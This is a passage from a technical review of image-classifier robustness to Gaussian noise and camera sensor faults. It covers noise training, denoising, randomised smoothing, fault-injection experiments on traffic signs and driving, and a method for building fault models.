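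In Rusak and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, training on noisy images recovered a similar share of the accuracy lost to noise, about 81%. A version trained on ImageNet-C's five noise levels scored about 67% under noise, against 29% for the ordinary network.

The 8 or 9 points of accuracy not recovered reflect both lost information and whatever the noise-trained networks failed to learn. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, accuracy was 99.4% on noisy training images but 62.2% on noisy test images, which suggests that this failure could be large. But the training result doesn't show that 99.4% is achievable on new pictures. The network had trained on each picture 200 times, with fresh noise each time, and recognising a familiar picture through noise is easier than classifying a new one.

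### A warning about JPEG files

Ford and colleagues' gain on ImageNet from training with noise almost disappeared when they tested on the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs, instead of adding the noise themselves. At severity 5, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%, although people can barely see the difference between the two sets of pictures. Its average accuracy across the severities was 40.3% on the JPEGs, compared with 36.6% for the ordinary network.

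Compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 3.7 points, which fits the earlier finding by Geirhos and colleagues that the file format made little difference. The noise-trained network seems to have adapted to noise that is completely independent between pixels, and compression slightly changes that noise.

Noise training is not always this fragile. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached its 67% on the same JPEG files. Their method differed in that they clipped the training noise to the valid pixel range, kept half of each batch clean and started from a network already trained on clean images. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered. Since most cameras save JPEGs, a developer should test a noise-trained network on files from the camera it will be used with.

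### Transfer to other kinds of damage

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that training on one kind of image distortion rarely improved accuracy on another and sometimes reduced it. A network trained on uniform noise performed close to random guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, although the two look similar to people. One possible reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels untouched and makes the rest exactly black or white. A network can learn to ignore those extreme pixels, but this doesn't help when every pixel has some noise.

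Rusak and colleagues were more optimistic after fine-tuning ResNet-50 at several noise levels. They found the best overall results at about σ = 0.5, where accuracy on the 12 kinds of ImageNet-C damage other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1% and clean accuracy barely changed (from 76.1% to 75.9%). Training on five weaker noise levels raised accuracy on those 12 kinds only to 45.2%, but it worked better on Gaussian noise, with 67% accuracy against 58%. The best σ therefore depends on the kind of damage expected in use.

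Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise, which could explain part of the disagreement. They also describe the transfer that Ford and colleagues found as very weak. But their own results look much like Ford and colleagues' when compared by kind of damage. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after noise training. Ford and colleagues' figures are for damage without JPEG compression.

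| Damage | Ford and colleagues, Inception v3 | Rusak and colleagues, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | +13 | +11 |
| Pixelation | +9 | +10 |
| JPEG compression | +7 | +9 |
| Elastic distortion | +5 | +5 |
| Defocus blur | +3 | +8 |
| Zoom blur | +1 | +6 |
| Brightness | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | −6 | 0 |
| Fog | −6 | −2 |

Averaged over these nine kinds, the gain was 3 points for Inception v3 and about 5 for ResNet-50. In both experiments, noise training helped most with the same kinds of damage and least with fog, contrast and brightness. The remaining difference could come from the network, the choice of σ, the clean half of each batch or the fine-tuning. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained ResNet-50 on noise from scratch than when they fine-tuned it.

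Training at a single heavy σ also seems to leave networks vulnerable to intermediate levels of noise. Rusak and colleagues scaled up random noise patterns until the network mislabelled the picture. The median length of the noise at that point was 39 for the ordinary network and 75 for the one trained at σ = 0.5. Clipped noise at σ = 0.5 has an average length of about 135, so the network trained on it mislabelled half of the pictures by the time the noise was a little over half as strong as in training.

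To close this gap, they trained a small second network to produce the most harmful noise it could, while the classifier learned to resist it. This raised the median length to 137. Accuracy on damage other than noise reached 47.7%, only slightly higher than after training with plain Gaussian noise. AugMix, which trains on blends of edits such as rotation and reduced colour depth, reached 50.4% without added noise.

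### Gains and losses by spatial frequency

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are fine details and sharp edges. Independent noise has the same power at every frequency, but photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so noise obscures the high frequencies first.

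A common approximation is that a photograph's power falls with the square of the frequency. Doubling σ multiplies the noise power by four, which halves the frequency above which the noise is stronger than the picture. A network trained on stronger noise therefore has to rely on a narrower band of low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to test images. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on Gaussian noise were much more robust to high-frequency waves than ordinary networks but less robust to low-frequency ones. This would explain why noise training helps with blur, which removes high frequencies that the network no longer relies on. Fog and low contrast mostly alter the low frequencies, which the network now relies on more.

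Ford and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation well. On the most severe contrast damage, an ordinary network scored 85.7%, one trained with noise of σ = 0.1 scored 19.4% and one trained with σ = 0.4 scored 18.0%. On the most severe fog, the three scored 76.6%, 38.0% and 24.0%. Across all the kinds of damage in their comparison, training with σ = 0.1 raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%, but σ = 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%. Training on noise could therefore make a classifier less accurate on images from an outdoor camera in fog.

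*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports Yin and colleagues' finding that randomly disturbing low frequencies during training did not make networks more robust to low-frequency changes, and made them less accurate on foggy images. Training on a mix of frequencies is more promising. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added waves of many frequencies to AugMix training on CIFAR-10, which greatly reduced the network's errors across the whole frequency range.

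Adversarial training, which uses images slightly altered to fool the network, also makes networks rely more on low frequencies. In tests by Ford and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 76.3% to 80.9%. However, Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, and its accuracy on the foggy images from 45.8% to 5.8%.

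### How many training images need noise

Adding noise to a small share of the training images may be enough to make a classifier more robust. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 0 to 100% of the training images corrupted by Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), salt-and-pepper noise or blur. They repeated each experiment ten times.

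With Gaussian noise, making 5% of the training images noisy produced most of the improvement on noisy test images, and accuracy levelled off after about 10%, or 4,500 images. The pattern was similar for salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels, where accuracy rose from about 25% for a network trained only on clean images to about 91% for one with noise in 10 to 20% of its training images. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92% even with far more noisy training images.

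Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues recommend σ = 0.1 or 0.3 as the best balance, because accuracy on noisy images was lower with σ = 0.5. But they tested each network at its own training σ, so the σ = 0.5 networks were tested on the noisiest images. They might not do worse than the others on the same images. The experiment shows that a developer can keep most training images clean, at least when the noise in use matches the noise in training.

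### What networks learn from very heavy noise

Image classifiers can learn from pictures too corrupted for people to recognize. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) gave each pixel in the training images a fixed probability of being replaced by a random value, then tested the networks on clean images. They used MNIST and two similar datasets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. With 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three.

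At about p = 0.9 and above, the networks behave like a very simple classifier that compares the test image with the average training image of each class. Let xₖ be pixel k of the test image, mᵢₖ the average of that pixel over the clean training images of class i, and mₖ its average over all classes. The network chooses the class with the highest score

(1/d) Σ xₖ(mᵢₖ − mₖ),

summed over the d pixels. Each noisy picture contains only a faint trace of its class. Adding up thousands of them cancels most of the noise and leaves the class average, while the details that distinguish one 7 from another are too weak to learn.

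Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive this rule for infinitely wide networks that take the pixels as a flat list, and it holds for any number of layers. They also predict that the ratio of signal to noise in the network's output is proportional to

(1 − p)² × number of pixels × training images per class.

If the surviving share of the picture falls from 10% to 5%, the network needs four times as many images per class to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio. Experiments with large but finite networks agreed closely with the theory. At p = 0.97, the ratio grew with the number of pixels times the number of images to the power 1.03, where the theory predicts 1. Below about p = 0.9, the networks began to learn more than the averages.

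This is far more noise than ordinary augmentation adds. For additive noise, p = 0.9 means the noise is nine times as strong as the picture's own variation. ImageNet pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so even Ford and colleagues' σ = 0.8 is only about 3.5 times that variation.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also varied the level of damage in both training and test images. At each test level, accuracy was highest when the training level was about the same. Training on heavier noise is therefore not a safe default, even though networks can learn from it.

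### Denoising before classification

A denoiser estimates the clean image from the noisy one. Nazaré and colleagues used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels whose surroundings look similar. The parameter h controls how different the surroundings may be, and the researchers set it to the known σ of the noise.

At σ ≈ 0.20, the filter cut the mean squared error of CIFAR-10 images to about a third and that of SVHN images to less than a fifth. Yet networks trained and tested on the filtered images were less accurate than those trained and tested on the noisy ones (62.8% against 66.1% on CIFAR-10, and 79.9% against 85.4% on SVHN). Nazaré and colleagues think the filter blurred away useful detail and that other settings might work better. Even with better settings, a filter can't raise the highest accuracy possible at a given noise level.

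Filtering worked much better against salt-and-pepper noise. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which discards isolated black and white pixels. When the noise affected half of the pixels, the filter raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 54.0% to 66.3%.

Denoising can help more when a network has trained only on clean pictures, because it can reduce the mismatch between training and test pictures, but it doesn't always succeed. Ford and colleagues tested several published methods for cleaning up ImageNet pictures before classification, including JPEG compression, a smoothing method and a learned denoiser. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. These methods were designed to counter small adversarial changes, so this is not a fair test of denoisers built for strong noise.

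Many denoisers need to know σ, and a wrong value causes two different problems. Suppose that some fine detail in a picture has a standard deviation of s. The best simple filter multiplies that part of the picture by

w = s²/(s² + σ²),

which leaves a mean squared error of (1 − w)²s² + w²σ². The table shows the result for s = 0.1 and a true noise level of 0.1, depending on the σ that the filter assumes.

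| Assumed σ | Detail and noise kept | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 100% | 0.0100 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.0068 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 50% | 0.0050 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.0068 |

The two wrong settings give the same error, but an assumed σ that is too low leaves most of the noise in the picture. One that is too high wipes out fine detail, which leaves little for a classifier that depends on fur or feathers. The correct setting for noisy pictures also harms clean ones, because it halves the contrast of their fine detail.

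A single σ is wrong for most pixels of a real camera because the noise depends on brightness. On Azzari and colleagues' phone sensor, a filter set for mid-grey would allow for about six times too much noise in black areas and too little in white ones. A sudden fault in the electronics could make σ wrong for every pixel. Demosaicing also correlates the noise between neighbouring pixels, and a filter designed for independent noise can preserve the resulting blotches as if they were real detail.

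Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis give other reasons for training on noise instead of denoising first. A learned denoiser is one more model to train, it may leave enough noise to mislead the classifier, and its effect on blurred or low-contrast pictures is uncertain. Ford and colleagues' experience with JPEG files supports the concern about remaining noise, since changes people could hardly see ruined a classifier's accuracy.

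### Voting over noisy copies

When the classifier is in use, randomised smoothing makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. To label the copies accurately, the classifier must be trained on noisy images or a denoiser must clean the copies first. Rusak and colleagues credit Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) with showing that this method provably defends against adversarial changes.

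Let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, no change to the original picture shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote, assuming enough copies. The formula is the same as for the distance to a flat boundary, but it is now a guarantee for a classifier with boundaries of any shape. Moving the picture by a distance r reduces the winning label's probability fastest if the boundary is flat and the move is straight towards it. Even then, the probability is still Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which doesn't fall to one half until r reaches R.

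If σ = 0.25 and the winning label has a probability of 90%, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this radius covers a change of 0.32 (82 grey levels) in one colour value, or a change of about 0.2 grey levels in every value at once.

In practice, the system has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 0.95. Much larger radii are impractical to confirm. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, a classifier's error rate in noise would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for its nearest error to be more than 5 away, and no realistic number of copies could confirm such a rate.

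Raising σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, as the falling accuracies in Ford and colleagues' ImageNet experiment show. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis object that a related method, which averages the network's probabilities over noisy copies, takes longer to run, can adapt too closely to one σ, and performs poorly on images with fog or low contrast.

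Denoisers based on diffusion models suit randomised smoothing. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so it learns to denoise at many known levels. In randomised smoothing, the system adds the noise itself, so σ is known. The model can denoise each copy at that level and pass the result to an ordinary classifier trained on clean pictures. The guarantee still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a classifier.

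Moderate camera noise has little effect on this arrangement. If the picture already has independent noise with σ = 0.1 and the system adds noise with σ = 0.25, the total is √(0.1² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.27, close to the level the denoiser is designed to remove. If the camera noise also reaches 0.25, the total is 0.35, and the denoiser will leave too much noise in the picture.

The guaranteed radius is of little use against noise across a whole picture. Noise with standard deviation σ moves a photograph of this size by about 388σ, so a radius of 0.32 covers only noise below σ ≈ 0.0008, which is less than the rounding error of an 8-bit file. The vote may well be right under much stronger noise, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The radius is more useful against isolated defects. A mid-grey pixel that gets stuck at white moves the picture by 0.87, which is within the radius of 0.95 from 100,000 unanimous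 copies, but two such pixels move it by 1.22, which exceeds that radius.

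## How classifiers respond to injected sensor faults

Gaussian noise takes one line of code to generate, while faulty cameras are hard to find, so noise would be a convenient substitute if a classifier's accuracy under noise predicted its accuracy under real faults. Testing this requires noise and faults of equal strength. One simple measure of strength is energy, the mean squared change per pixel.

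### Matching energy

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an energy of 0.01. On a plain mid-grey image, a pixel that turns black or white changes by 0.5, and the square of that is 0.25. If a share q of the pixels fails in this way, the two energies are equal when

0.25 × q = σ², or q = 4σ².

At σ = 0.1, the matching share of faulty pixels, q, is 4%, or about 31 pixels in an image the size of an MNIST digit. The noise and the faults then each move the image a distance of about 2.8. Matching the noise at severity 3 of ImageNet-C would require faults in 13% of the pixels, and severity 5 would require 58%. Ten years of normal ageing damages about 4 pixels per million, which is equal in energy to noise with σ = 0.001.

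Failed pixels and Gaussian noise of equal energy are about equally harmful to one kind of classifier, a linear one that gives every pixel a weight of similar size. This assumes that each failed pixel is equally likely to turn black or white. By the central limit theorem, the total change towards the decision boundary then has nearly the same distribution in both cases, so an image with a margin of 0.23 has an error rate of about 1% with either.

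By contrast, when a classifier reads only one pixel, a failure changes that pixel by 0.5. Half of these failures move the value toward the decision boundary, which changes the classification if the margin is below 0.5.

| Margin | Error rate, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 | Error rate, 4% of pixels failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 2% |
| 0.23 | 1.1% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 2% |

When pixels fail, the error rate is q/2 regardless of the margin. It rises in proportion to the number of failures, starting with the first, whereas the error rate under Gaussian noise is flat at first.

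Energy also does not depend on the sign of the changes. If all 31 failed pixels turn black and the classifier adds up the pixels with equal weights, the image moves 0.55 along the line to the boundary. If the margin is 0.23, the classifier misclassifies nearly every such image when the boundary lies on the darker side, and none when it lies on the brighter side.

Maximum pooling also responds differently to black and white failures. Suppose a network takes the maximum of each 2-by-2 block of pixels in the mid-grey image. If 4% of the pixels turn white, 15% of the blocks become white. If 4% turn black, a block changes only when all four of its pixels fail, which happens in about 3 blocks per million.

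A defective pixel stays in the same position in every image. A classifier's accuracy may therefore differ greatly between two cameras with five dead pixels each, if one has them in a corner and the other has them in a region the classifier relies on. Accuracy averaged over random pixel positions may not be close to the accuracy for either camera.

### A few bad pixels on digits and photographs

*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* altered between one and five pixels per image and repeated each test 25 times with randomly chosen positions. Dead pixels had a value of 0 in every colour, hot pixels had a value of 1 in every colour, and stuck pixels had a random value between 0 and 1 in each colour. Both networks had trained only on undamaged images.

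On MNIST, dead pixels had little effect, but stuck pixels lowered accuracy by roughly 30 points and hot pixels by roughly 45. On CIFAR-10, hot pixels lowered accuracy the most, by only about 6 points, and stuck pixels lowered it the least. These losses appear to be for five altered pixels. Accuracy fell linearly as the number of altered pixels grew. With two, the largest losses were 19 points on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10, about two-fifths of the largest losses above.

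The black background of the digits explains most of this pattern. A dead pixel in the background changes nothing, because its value was already 0. A hot pixel there changes the value by the full range of 1, so five of them add as much energy as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08. On a mid-grey photograph of CIFAR-10 size, five hot pixels add only as much as noise with σ ≈ 0.035. The digit network also uses maximum pooling, which passes on an isolated bright pixel and discards an isolated dark one.

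Energy alone does not predict the loss of accuracy, though. On a black background, a stuck pixel has on average one-third of the energy of a hot one, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, but stuck pixels reduce accuracy by about two-thirds as much. Accuracy also falls in a straight line, which looks more like the result for the one-pixel classifier above than the S-shaped curve for Gaussian noise.

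The size of the loss on MNIST is probably not typical. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary digit network was still 95.2% accurate under impulse noise, which also sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Five pixels in 784 is also about 1,500 times the density of defects a camera would develop in ten years at the ageing rate given earlier. Shrinking a large photograph also dilutes each defect. Averaging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels reduces a change of 1 in a single pixel to 0.004, or one grey level.

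Training on damaged images removed most of the accuracy loss. A digit network trained with seven hot pixels per image scored above 97% on test images with two bad pixels, for all three kinds of defect. On CIFAR-10, training with two stuck pixels worked best and kept accuracy above 86% on all three. Training with dead pixels lowered accuracy on images with hot pixels by up to 4 points, so robustness did not carry over reliably even between two defects that differ only in sign.

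### Camera failures in object detection and driving

Ceccarelli and Secci wrote software to simulate the failures on their list that visibly alter the picture. They applied these failures, in 130 configurations, to street photographs from KITTI, a data set for autonomous driving. They tested six object detectors, which draw boxes around cars instead of giving the whole picture one label. Four detectors use a single camera. The other two use a stereo pair, and the failures were simulated in only one camera of the pair.

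Each detector's score was its average precision, which is the mean of its precision at 40 levels of recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that contain a car, and recall is the share of the cars that it finds. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 70%, so a detector can lose points by placing a box badly as well as by missing a car.

They also tested 17 of the failure configurations in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a trained agent steered a car using one camera and the car's speed. Each configuration was tested in 150 runs through a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, in three kinds of weather. A run failed if the car hit something or ran out of time. Including the runs with an undamaged camera, there were 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving.

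| Failure | Object detectors | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Banding | At worst from 88% to 84% | 6 collisions, against 4 without damage |
| Dead pixels | At worst from 88% to 84%, with up to 500 | 5 collisions with one dead pixel |
| Scratched lens | Mostly within 5% of the clean score | Among the worst |
| Condensation | Severe if it covers much of the picture | Among the worst |
| Strong blur | Every detector below 60% | Among the worst |
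| Missing noise reduction | Gradual fall as the noise grows | Among the worst |
| Wrong brightness | Severe at the extremes | Among the worst when the image is black |
| No colour | Below 10% for all four single-camera detectors | In between |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | Often a loss of more than half | In between |

Four, five and six collisions in 150 runs are too close to tell apart. Ceccarelli and Secci describe the agent as robust to 200 dead pixels but also cite the number of collisions as evidence that barely visible failures affect its decisions. The agent's images are 384 by 160 pixels, so 200 dead pixels are 0.3% of the total. On a mid-grey picture, they have the same energy as Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 0.03, which is much weaker than the weakest noise in ImageNet-C. Dead pixels may look harmless in these experiments mainly because there were so few of them.

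The agent's training included pixel dropout, which blanks random pixels, along with blur, Gaussian noise and colour changes. The dropout could explain the agent's tolerance of dead pixels, but it still did badly with blur and noise.

A scratched lens had little effect on most detectors but was among the worst failures for the driving agent, which had to plan a path from much smaller images. Most of the agent's collisions happened in turns, and on straight roads it could usually still avoid the vehicle in front. It even completed some straight runs with a black image by driving forward with nothing in the way. The harm a fault does therefore depends on the task, and a single accuracy figure, whether for noise or for the fault itself, can't capture that.

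### Thirteen failures on traffic signs

Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) tested traffic-sign classifiers in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*. They used pictures from three datasets, GTSRB (Germany), DITS (Italy) and BelgiumTSC (Belgium), and sorted the signs into eight or nine broad classes. They fine-tuned AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2 on undamaged pictures, then damaged the pictures with 13 types of camera failure in 103 configurations.

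They simulated dirt, ice, rain, condensation and a broken lens by overlaying real photographs of each on the images of signs. Dead pixels appeared as black lines or as up to 1,000 scattered black pixels. As in their 2023 paper, they simulated missing noise reduction with speckle noise, which leaves black areas black.

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for each failure's most harmful configuration. Each figure is for whichever of the three networks did best on that failure and data set, so a developer who had to choose one network in advance could see a larger loss. The best accuracies on clean images were 99.4% on GTSRB, 96.0% on DITS and 99.7% on BelgiumTSC.

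| Failure | GTSRB | DITS | BelgiumTSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing noise reduction | 57 | 64 | 77 |
| Wrong brightness | 40 | 60 | 67 |
| Broken lens | 52 | 35 | 53 |
| Ice | 26 | 60 | 39 |
| No colour | 13 | 15 | 40 |
| Rain | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Blur | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Missing demosaicing | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| Dead pixels | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Dirt | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Banding | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Condensation | 2 | 3 | 1 |
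| Uncorrected colour fringes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Noise lowered accuracy the most on all three data sets, partly because its strongest setting was extreme and the different failures were not matched in strength. The weakest noise lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points on GTSRB and 0.2 on BelgiumTSC. Colour fringes, which severely degraded the object detectors, had almost no effect on the classifiers, perhaps because a classifier doesn't need to locate the edges of a sign precisely.

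Accuracy under noise was a rough guide to which network would do best under other faults. AlexNet was the most accurate of the three networks under noise on every data set, and it also always came first with wrong brightness, a broken lens, ice and rain. But with dead pixels, MobileNetV2 did better on two of the three data sets, and AlexNet never came first with dirt or missing colour. Across the 12 other faults and three data sets, AlexNet was the most accurate in 18 of 36 comparisons, whereas a network picked at random would have been the most accurate in 12 on average.

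Atif and colleagues examined a few pictures with LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an image influenced the classifier's answer. AlexNet relied on areas scattered over the sign, and InceptionV3 on areas close together. A scratch is more likely to cover all the areas a classifier relies on when they are close together. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a classifier that uses only one pixel is vulnerable to a single failure, but a few pictures are weak evidence.

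Combining three frames of the same sign often helped. On GTSRB, where the frames come from a car approaching the sign, the largest loss fell from 52 to 11 points with a broken lens and from 26 to 2 with ice, but only from 57 to 38 with noise. On BelgiumTSC, where the three frames come from different cameras at the same moment, the largest loss with noise stayed at 77 points. Using three frames also removed all the loss from dead pixels on GTSRB. If the simulation moved the dead pixels between frames, the benefit could be smaller with a real camera, where they would stay in the same places.

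### What training on altered images recovered

In follow-up work, the same group retrained the three networks on a mixture of clean and damaged sign images. With the most harmful noise setting, the best accuracy rose from 42% to almost 100% on GTSRB, from 32% to 65% on DITS and from 23% to 86% on BelgiumTSC. With a broken lens, the best accuracy was at least 90% on all three datasets. Extreme brightness remained the hardest case, at 46% on DITS and 67% on BelgiumTSC, probably because a nearly white image has lost most of its information. Accuracy on clean images also improved slightly.

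These figures are optimistic for a real camera. The test pictures had the same 103 kinds of damage as the training pictures, including the same overlays of scratches and dirt, so the networks could learn to ignore those patterns.

A smaller experiment with MobileNetV2 on DITS is more informative about Gaussian noise. The researchers trained a separate network for each failure, such as noise or banding, using clean signs plus signs with that failure. The table compares the lowest accuracy under each failure with that of a network trained only on clean signs. "No gain" means that training with noise did not raise the lowest accuracy.

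| Failure in the test | Lowest accuracy, clean training | Points gained by training on noise | Points gained by training on this failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing noise reduction | 31.8% | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Banding | 71.9% | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| Missing demosaicing | 72.8% | 12.0 | 22.9 |
| Ice | 30.4% | 10.7 | 54.1 |
| No colour | 79.0% | 8.6 | 18.1 |
| Wrong brightness | 29.4% | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| Dead pixels | 84.9% | No gain | 11.8 |
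| Blur | 74.7% | No gain | 21.1 |
| Dirt | 74.0% | No gain | 22.0 |
| Broken lens | 56.9% | No gain | 35.6 |

Training on noise prepared the network for banding nearly as well as training on banding itself. Noise and banding both add fine variations in brightness all over the picture. Training on noise did not help with dead pixels, dirt or scratches, which hide parts of the picture. Training on any one of the 12 other failures also failed to prepare the network for the worst noise.

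The result for blur disagrees with the experiments of Ford, Rusak and their colleagues, in which training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on blurred photographs. The speckle noise or the extreme settings may explain the difference. It may also be due to chance, because this comparison covers one network on one data set.

### Changing a real camera's settings

All these experiments altered finished pictures with software. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took new photographs. They displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

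The test set covers all 27 combinations of three ISO settings, three shutter speeds and three apertures, and also includes pictures taken with automatic exposure. The longest exposure with the widest aperture collects about 2,560 times as much light as the shortest with the narrowest. The pictures contain real sensor noise, but many are also far too dark or too bright, so the effects of noise and exposure are hard to separate.

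ResNet-50 was 86.3% accurate on the original pictures and averaged 50.2% over the 27 combinations. With the lamps on, the best settings gave 79.0% and the worst 4.5%. Automatic exposure gave 32.2%, which was worse than the average manual setting. Baek and colleagues point out that cameras are designed to set exposure for human viewers, and that the pictures the network classified best were sometimes so pale that people could hardly recognise them. The researchers used the test results to identify the best settings, so settings chosen in advance would probably improve accuracy less.

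Researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 in six ways and tested it on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES to see whether robustness to synthetic damage carries over to real photographs. "Simple edits" are changes to colour and tone. "Strong edits" adds AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through altered neural networks. "Real photographs" means half of the training images came from the ImageNet-ES studio.

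| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple edits | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Simple and strong edits | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real photographs | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Real photographs, simple edits | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Real photographs, simple and strong edits | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The six networks' rankings on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES are almost unrelated. Their rank correlation is 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order. The second-best network on ImageNet-C is the worst on ImageNet-ES. However, several of the differences between networks are under one point, and the fine-tuning used few distinct pictures.

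In another comparison by Baek and colleagues, however, a ResNet-50 trained with the same strong edits and more pictures scored 61.4% over the 27 combinations, 11 percentage points more than an ordinary ResNet-50. The extra training pictures may account for much of that gain, so it remains unclear how the strong edits affect accuracy on real photographs.

The ranking of architectures doesn't settle the question either. The largest networks trained on web images scored highest on ImageNet-ES (79.6% for DINOv2-g and 77.6% for OpenCLIP-h), which fits their good results on synthetic corruptions. But EfficientNet-B3 scored 66.2%, slightly above the 65.6% of the much larger SwinV2-B, whereas an EfficientNet did far worse than a Swin network on noisy Tamil handwriting. The network versions and tasks differ, and ImageNet-C averages noise with 12 or more other corruptions. A proper comparison would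 test the same networks on Gaussian noise alone and on photographs from a noisy camera.

Photographing a screen also differs from photographing an object because the screen emits its own light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which addresses this. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that the new collection uses printed pictures, six kinds of lighting instead of two, and a test set of 192,000 photographs, three times as many as in ImageNet-ES. Both collections vary the settings of a working camera, so neither contains faults such as dead pixels or banding from a defective circuit.

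### Which faults Gaussian noise can represent

Abnormally high read noise is the sensor fault that Gaussian noise represents best, because it is the only one that can meet all of the Gaussian model's assumptions. An accuracy curve measured with Gaussian noise should apply directly to this fault if σ describes the noise left after the camera's processing. This conclusion is based on the physics, since none of the injection experiments above tested read noise separately. Gaussian noise is also a reasonable substitute for missing noise reduction if σ varies with the brightness of the picture.

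The evidence on banding is encouraging but indirect. Training with noise helped one network handle it, but banding was also one of the mildest failures in both sets of experiments. Banding errors are correlated, so stronger stripes could still do more or less harm than noise of equal energy.

Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for defective pixels, particularly bright ones on a dark background. To measure the effect of defective pixels, a developer should inject them at fixed positions, repeat the test with many sets of positions, and report the worst cases as well as the average. Gaussian noise cannot simulate wrong brightness, missing colour, blur or an obstructed lens, which can severely reduce accuracy without adding random noise.

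The main missing evidence is a comparison of Gaussian noise and sensor faults at matched strength. Atif and colleagues' comparison of networks comes closest, but it used speckle noise and only three networks. Testing a wider range of networks on Gaussian noise and on each fault at equal energy would show how closely the network rankings agree. Photographs from defective sensors would then show whether the simulated faults are realistic, including how demosaicing and compression alter them.

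## Modelling and detecting sensor faults in operation

A camera in use produces mostly good frames and some damaged ones, and the damage varies. To estimate how often the classifier will be wrong, a developer has to build a fault model by combining an accuracy curve for each fault with measurements of how often that fault occurs. The developer also needs to detect faults while the camera is running, when nobody is checking the labels.

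### A fault model in four steps

1. List the faults that the camera could develop.
2. Measure the size and frequency of each fault on the actual camera.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy at each size.
4. Average these accuracies over the distribution of sizes.

The fourth step is the sum

expected accuracy = Σ P(k, s) × A(k, s),

where P(k, s) is the share of frames with fault k at size s and A(k, s) is the accuracy on those frames. The sum includes undamaged frames.

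The list can start from Ceccarelli and Secci's 26 camera failures or from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which covers cameras, lidar and radar. The 2026 paper sorts faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Its free software simulates camera faults with 41 routines at four severities. The software can arrange faults in bursts (unbroken runs of damaged frames), and it labels each frame with the fault and its severity. The routines imitate symptoms, and the researchers did not study specific hardware breakdowns experimentally, so a developer can't assume that the four severities match the faults of a particular camera.

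For the second step, the photon-transfer method measures noise, and frames taken with the lens covered show hot pixels. How often a fault occurs is harder to measure. If a fault never appears in 1,000 hours of recording, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

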